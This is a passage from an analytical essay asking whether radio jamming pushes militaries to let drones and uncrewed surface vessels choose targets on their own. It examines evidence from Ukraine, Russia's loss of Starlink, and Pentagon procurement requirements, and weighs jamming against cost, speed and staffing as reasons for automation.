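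Proving such a low error rate takes a lot of testing. A run of about 150 attack decisions without a mistake would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2 per cent are wrong. To show that the software mistakes fewer than 1 civilian vessel in 2,600 for a target, it would have to view about 7,700 civilian vessels without a false alarm. A navy could do much of this with recorded images, but repeated frames of the same ferry wouldn't count as separate tests. The navy would also have to recheck the results whenever the enemy changed its decoys.

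The public accounts of American demonstrations described earlier contain no such figures. Cooperative vessels in a trial are also probably easier to classify than unfamiliar vessels in a busy strait.

Target recognition is better documented for Ukraine's aerial drones, but the published figures mostly measure range and steering accuracy rather than how often the software mistakes, for example, a minibus for an armoured vehicle. CSIS reports that the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. A kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR locks on from 1 km, hits within about 90 cm and can follow targets moving at up to 64 km/h.

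CSIS's paper also gives a mixed account of decoys. Its summary says AI counters decoys that can fool the human eye, but its longer discussion lists decoys among the things that confuse both software and operators. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make recognition harder, and USVs would face all of these conditions.

At sea, the most direct evidence comes from the head of Group 13, the Ukrainian military intelligence unit that operates the Magura boats. In Associated Press' *As sea drones force Russia to retreat, Ukraine examines ways to launch* (2025), he described the search for targets as "part operator, part AI" and said that a future boat would search independently, distinguish civilian vessels from military ones and "make more of the decisions". So Ukraine probably didn't yet trust its boats to do this alone. He added that Ukraine had a "huge amount" of data for training the software,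 though software trained on recordings from the Black Sea may perform poorly among fishing fleets in the South China Sea.

### What jamming changed in the air over Ukraine

The clearest evidence that jamming encourages automation comes from small attack drones. CSIS describes "last-mile navigation", in which software takes over the final approach after an operator has confirmed a target within visual range. It reports that this guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

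Those figures come from interviews, including some with companies that make the technology, so they may be too high. The gain also depends on how skilled the operator already was. Missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but highly skilled operators manage 30 to 50 per cent, so their gain is much smaller than those figures imply.

CSIS identifies four causes of operators' difficulties: jamming, signal delays of 2 to 3 seconds, hills and buildings that block the radio, and targets that move unpredictably. A perfect link would remove the first three, but the operator would still have to hit a moving vehicle. CSIS doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

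The independence involved is also small. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and an attack boat at 20 metres a second would take 15. Software that guides a weapon through those seconds covers a gap in the link after a person has chosen the target. A USV that picks its own targets during three days without a link would need a different kind of permission.

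Other accounts describe the same limited role for software. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. The article lists resistance to electronic warfare first among its benefits. An Estonian team has developed a drone that keeps navigating when jammers block its radio and satellite navigation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, but navigation is a separate task from choosing a target.

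A few weapons come closer to letting software choose the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups, but Just Security reports that the drones could identify and prioritise targets with computer vision and adjust their course after losing the signal. If the drones used those functions, the software may have chosen which aircraft in a group to hit.

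Russia's V2U drone is the strongest evidence for the incentive argument. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can operate where jamming prevents radio control and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. But the description comes from Russia's enemy, and the drone's capabilities don't establish how Russia uses it. Actual use is also hard to establish for the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts therefore called it fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

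When CSIS did its research, people in Ukraine's forces still made engagement decisions despite heavy jamming, and operators could override autonomous functions. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with more advanced AI, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Officials wanted more autonomy wherever it helped, so people may have kept control partly because of the technology's limits at the time.

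### What happened at sea

CSIS lists extending autonomy to sea platforms as a future challenge. In December 2025, Group 13 still controlled its Magura boats remotely, using suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches. The Associated Press linked the unit's interest in more AI to better targeting and a lighter workload for operators. Group 13's commander may also have had jamming in mind, since his unit faces plenty of it, but he doesn't mention it in his published remarks.

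Group 13 has since used its boats to carry small attack drones. In late July 2026 the drones hit the command vehicle of a Russian radar and another piece of radar equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Magura drone carriers struck Russian radar assets in occupied Crimea* (2026). Each drone launched from a boat needs its own link, which gives an enemy more connections to jam. According to the agency's account, the basic Magura V5 can swarm and handle targets with some automation. This automation could mean following a ship that an operator has picked, or finding one itself.

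Russia's sea drones are a useful test, because they lost their main link almost overnight when SpaceX blocked their access to Starlink in February 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026* (2026) reports a claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that the block ended a planned campaign and that the other communications systems Russia tried failed or were too unstable.

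Russia's experience suggests that poor links don't quickly lead to machine targeting. Russia had good reason to switch its boats to machine targeting, which it had already used in the air with the V2U, but it apparently looked for another link instead. Three Russian boats that Ukraine destroyed in June again carried Starlink terminals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's sea drones run on smuggled Starlink* (2026), and Beskrestnov said Russia had no other way to control boats at long range.

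This is decent evidence that a navy can lose its links without handing over the decision to fire. It doesn't show that Russia chose restraint, because Russia may have lacked software that could recognise a ship from a small, wet, rolling boat. Beskrestnov also speaks for one side of the war, and he hinted that he knew where Russia was heading next but didn't explain.

The air war supports his basic point about the harm from losing Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that the same block was already degrading Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. This is evidence that Russia has a strong incentive to replace Starlink, though it could do so with a new link.

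### What the Pentagon is asking companies to build

American purchasing documents specify much more autonomy for steering than for firing. In January 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit sought small boats that could work in groups to pursue a "noncooperative, maneuvering vessel" (Breaking Defense, 2024). The boats' onboard systems also had to keep performing set tasks if they lost contact with their human overseers, according to TWZ's *Interceptor Drone Boat Swarm Vision Laid Out By Pentagon*. Chasing a vessel without that contact is a substantial step, because the boat may have to recognise it among others, but the requirement doesn't settle who may open fire at the end of the chase.

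The Navy's March 2026 notice for medium USVs has a similar gap. Vessels must be able to operate autonomously with every transmitter off, and the Navy would like them to carry out five days of pre-planned manoeuvres without communications. It would also like the distant operator to have an emergency stop, which TWZ reports would shut down the engines and leave the vessel drifting. The published requirements don't include an emergency stop for weapons. A ship built to these requirements could be out of contact for days, which would give the Navy an incentive to delegate the decision to fire, but the requirements don't oblige it to do so.

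The most relevant document is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)*, a competition with up to $100 million in funding and a first deadline of 10 August 2026. It seeks uncrewed surface vessels that each carry at least two aerial drones, including one with an explosive payload of 2 kg or more. The organisers expect interference and ask for communications that allow "direct operator supervision" and navigation that works without satellites. They want operators to keep "positive control" of the boats and drones throughout a mission and to be able to operate every engagement function remotely.

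Autonomous interception was central to the Defense Innovation Unit's 2024 request, but in the 2026 competition it is "desired but not required". If worsening jamming were steadily moving the decision to fire from people to machines, one would expect the opposite change. However, the two projects seek different products, so the difference doesn't prove that policy changed, and the competition also rewards systems that need less manual supervision.

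The competition's test plan lists active jamming as part of a test of autonomous transit, and simulated interception of manoeuvring threats as a separate item. A system could therefore pass both without showing that an operator's order to strike gets through jamming. A combined test would show which systems let people keep the decision to fire during an attack.

### Speed, cost and staffing

Officials mostly cite cost, numbers and speed as their reasons for wanting more autonomy. In *Low-cost. Attritable. No Regrets*, Eisenberg (2025) reports that Rear Admiral Michael Mattis said at a panel on the lessons of Ukraine that the Navy must get to autonomous systems "at size and scale". "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose. The account does not mention jamming or authority to fire.

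Defense Secretary Hegseth gave similar reasons when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that he cited the pace of war, cheap precision weapons and the need for "both quality and quantity". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission from a memo of 30 November. The mission emphasises "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and winning the cost exchange, which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The target in the memo is for the command to start work by October 2027.

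Officials' public silence about jamming is weak evidence that jamming doesn't matter, since they have good reason not to reveal weaknesses in their links. Admiral Caudle's "Delegated Autonomy Levels" come closer to supporting the argument that poor links encourage delegation, because they depend partly on whether a unit can act without waiting for higher headquarters. But a unit might act without waiting because its link is down or because the battle is moving too fast, and Caudle doesn't distinguish between these reasons in his published remarks.

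Navies have clearly automated firing for the sake of speed where no long link was involved. The Phalanx gun, which entered service on American warships in 1980, can detect and fire at an incoming missile by itself, although sailors are aboard the same ship. A USV under missile attack would have just as little time to respond, even with a flawless satellite connection.

Staffing is another reason to delegate, and better links can't remove it. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people per drone, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and the commander who decides whether to engage. At that rate, 24 boats attacking at once would need 72 to 144 people. Software could replace most of them and still leave the decision to a commander, but that commander could easily become the next bottleneck if 24 requests arrived together.

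A fleet that delegated the decision to fire because of poor links would give software more freedom when contact dropped and take it back when contact returned. Delegation for reasons of speed or staffing would not depend on whether the links worked. None of the American requirements from 2025 and 2026 described here includes a rule that ties a weapon's freedom to loss of contact, though a classified annex or a software setting could contain one without outsiders knowing.
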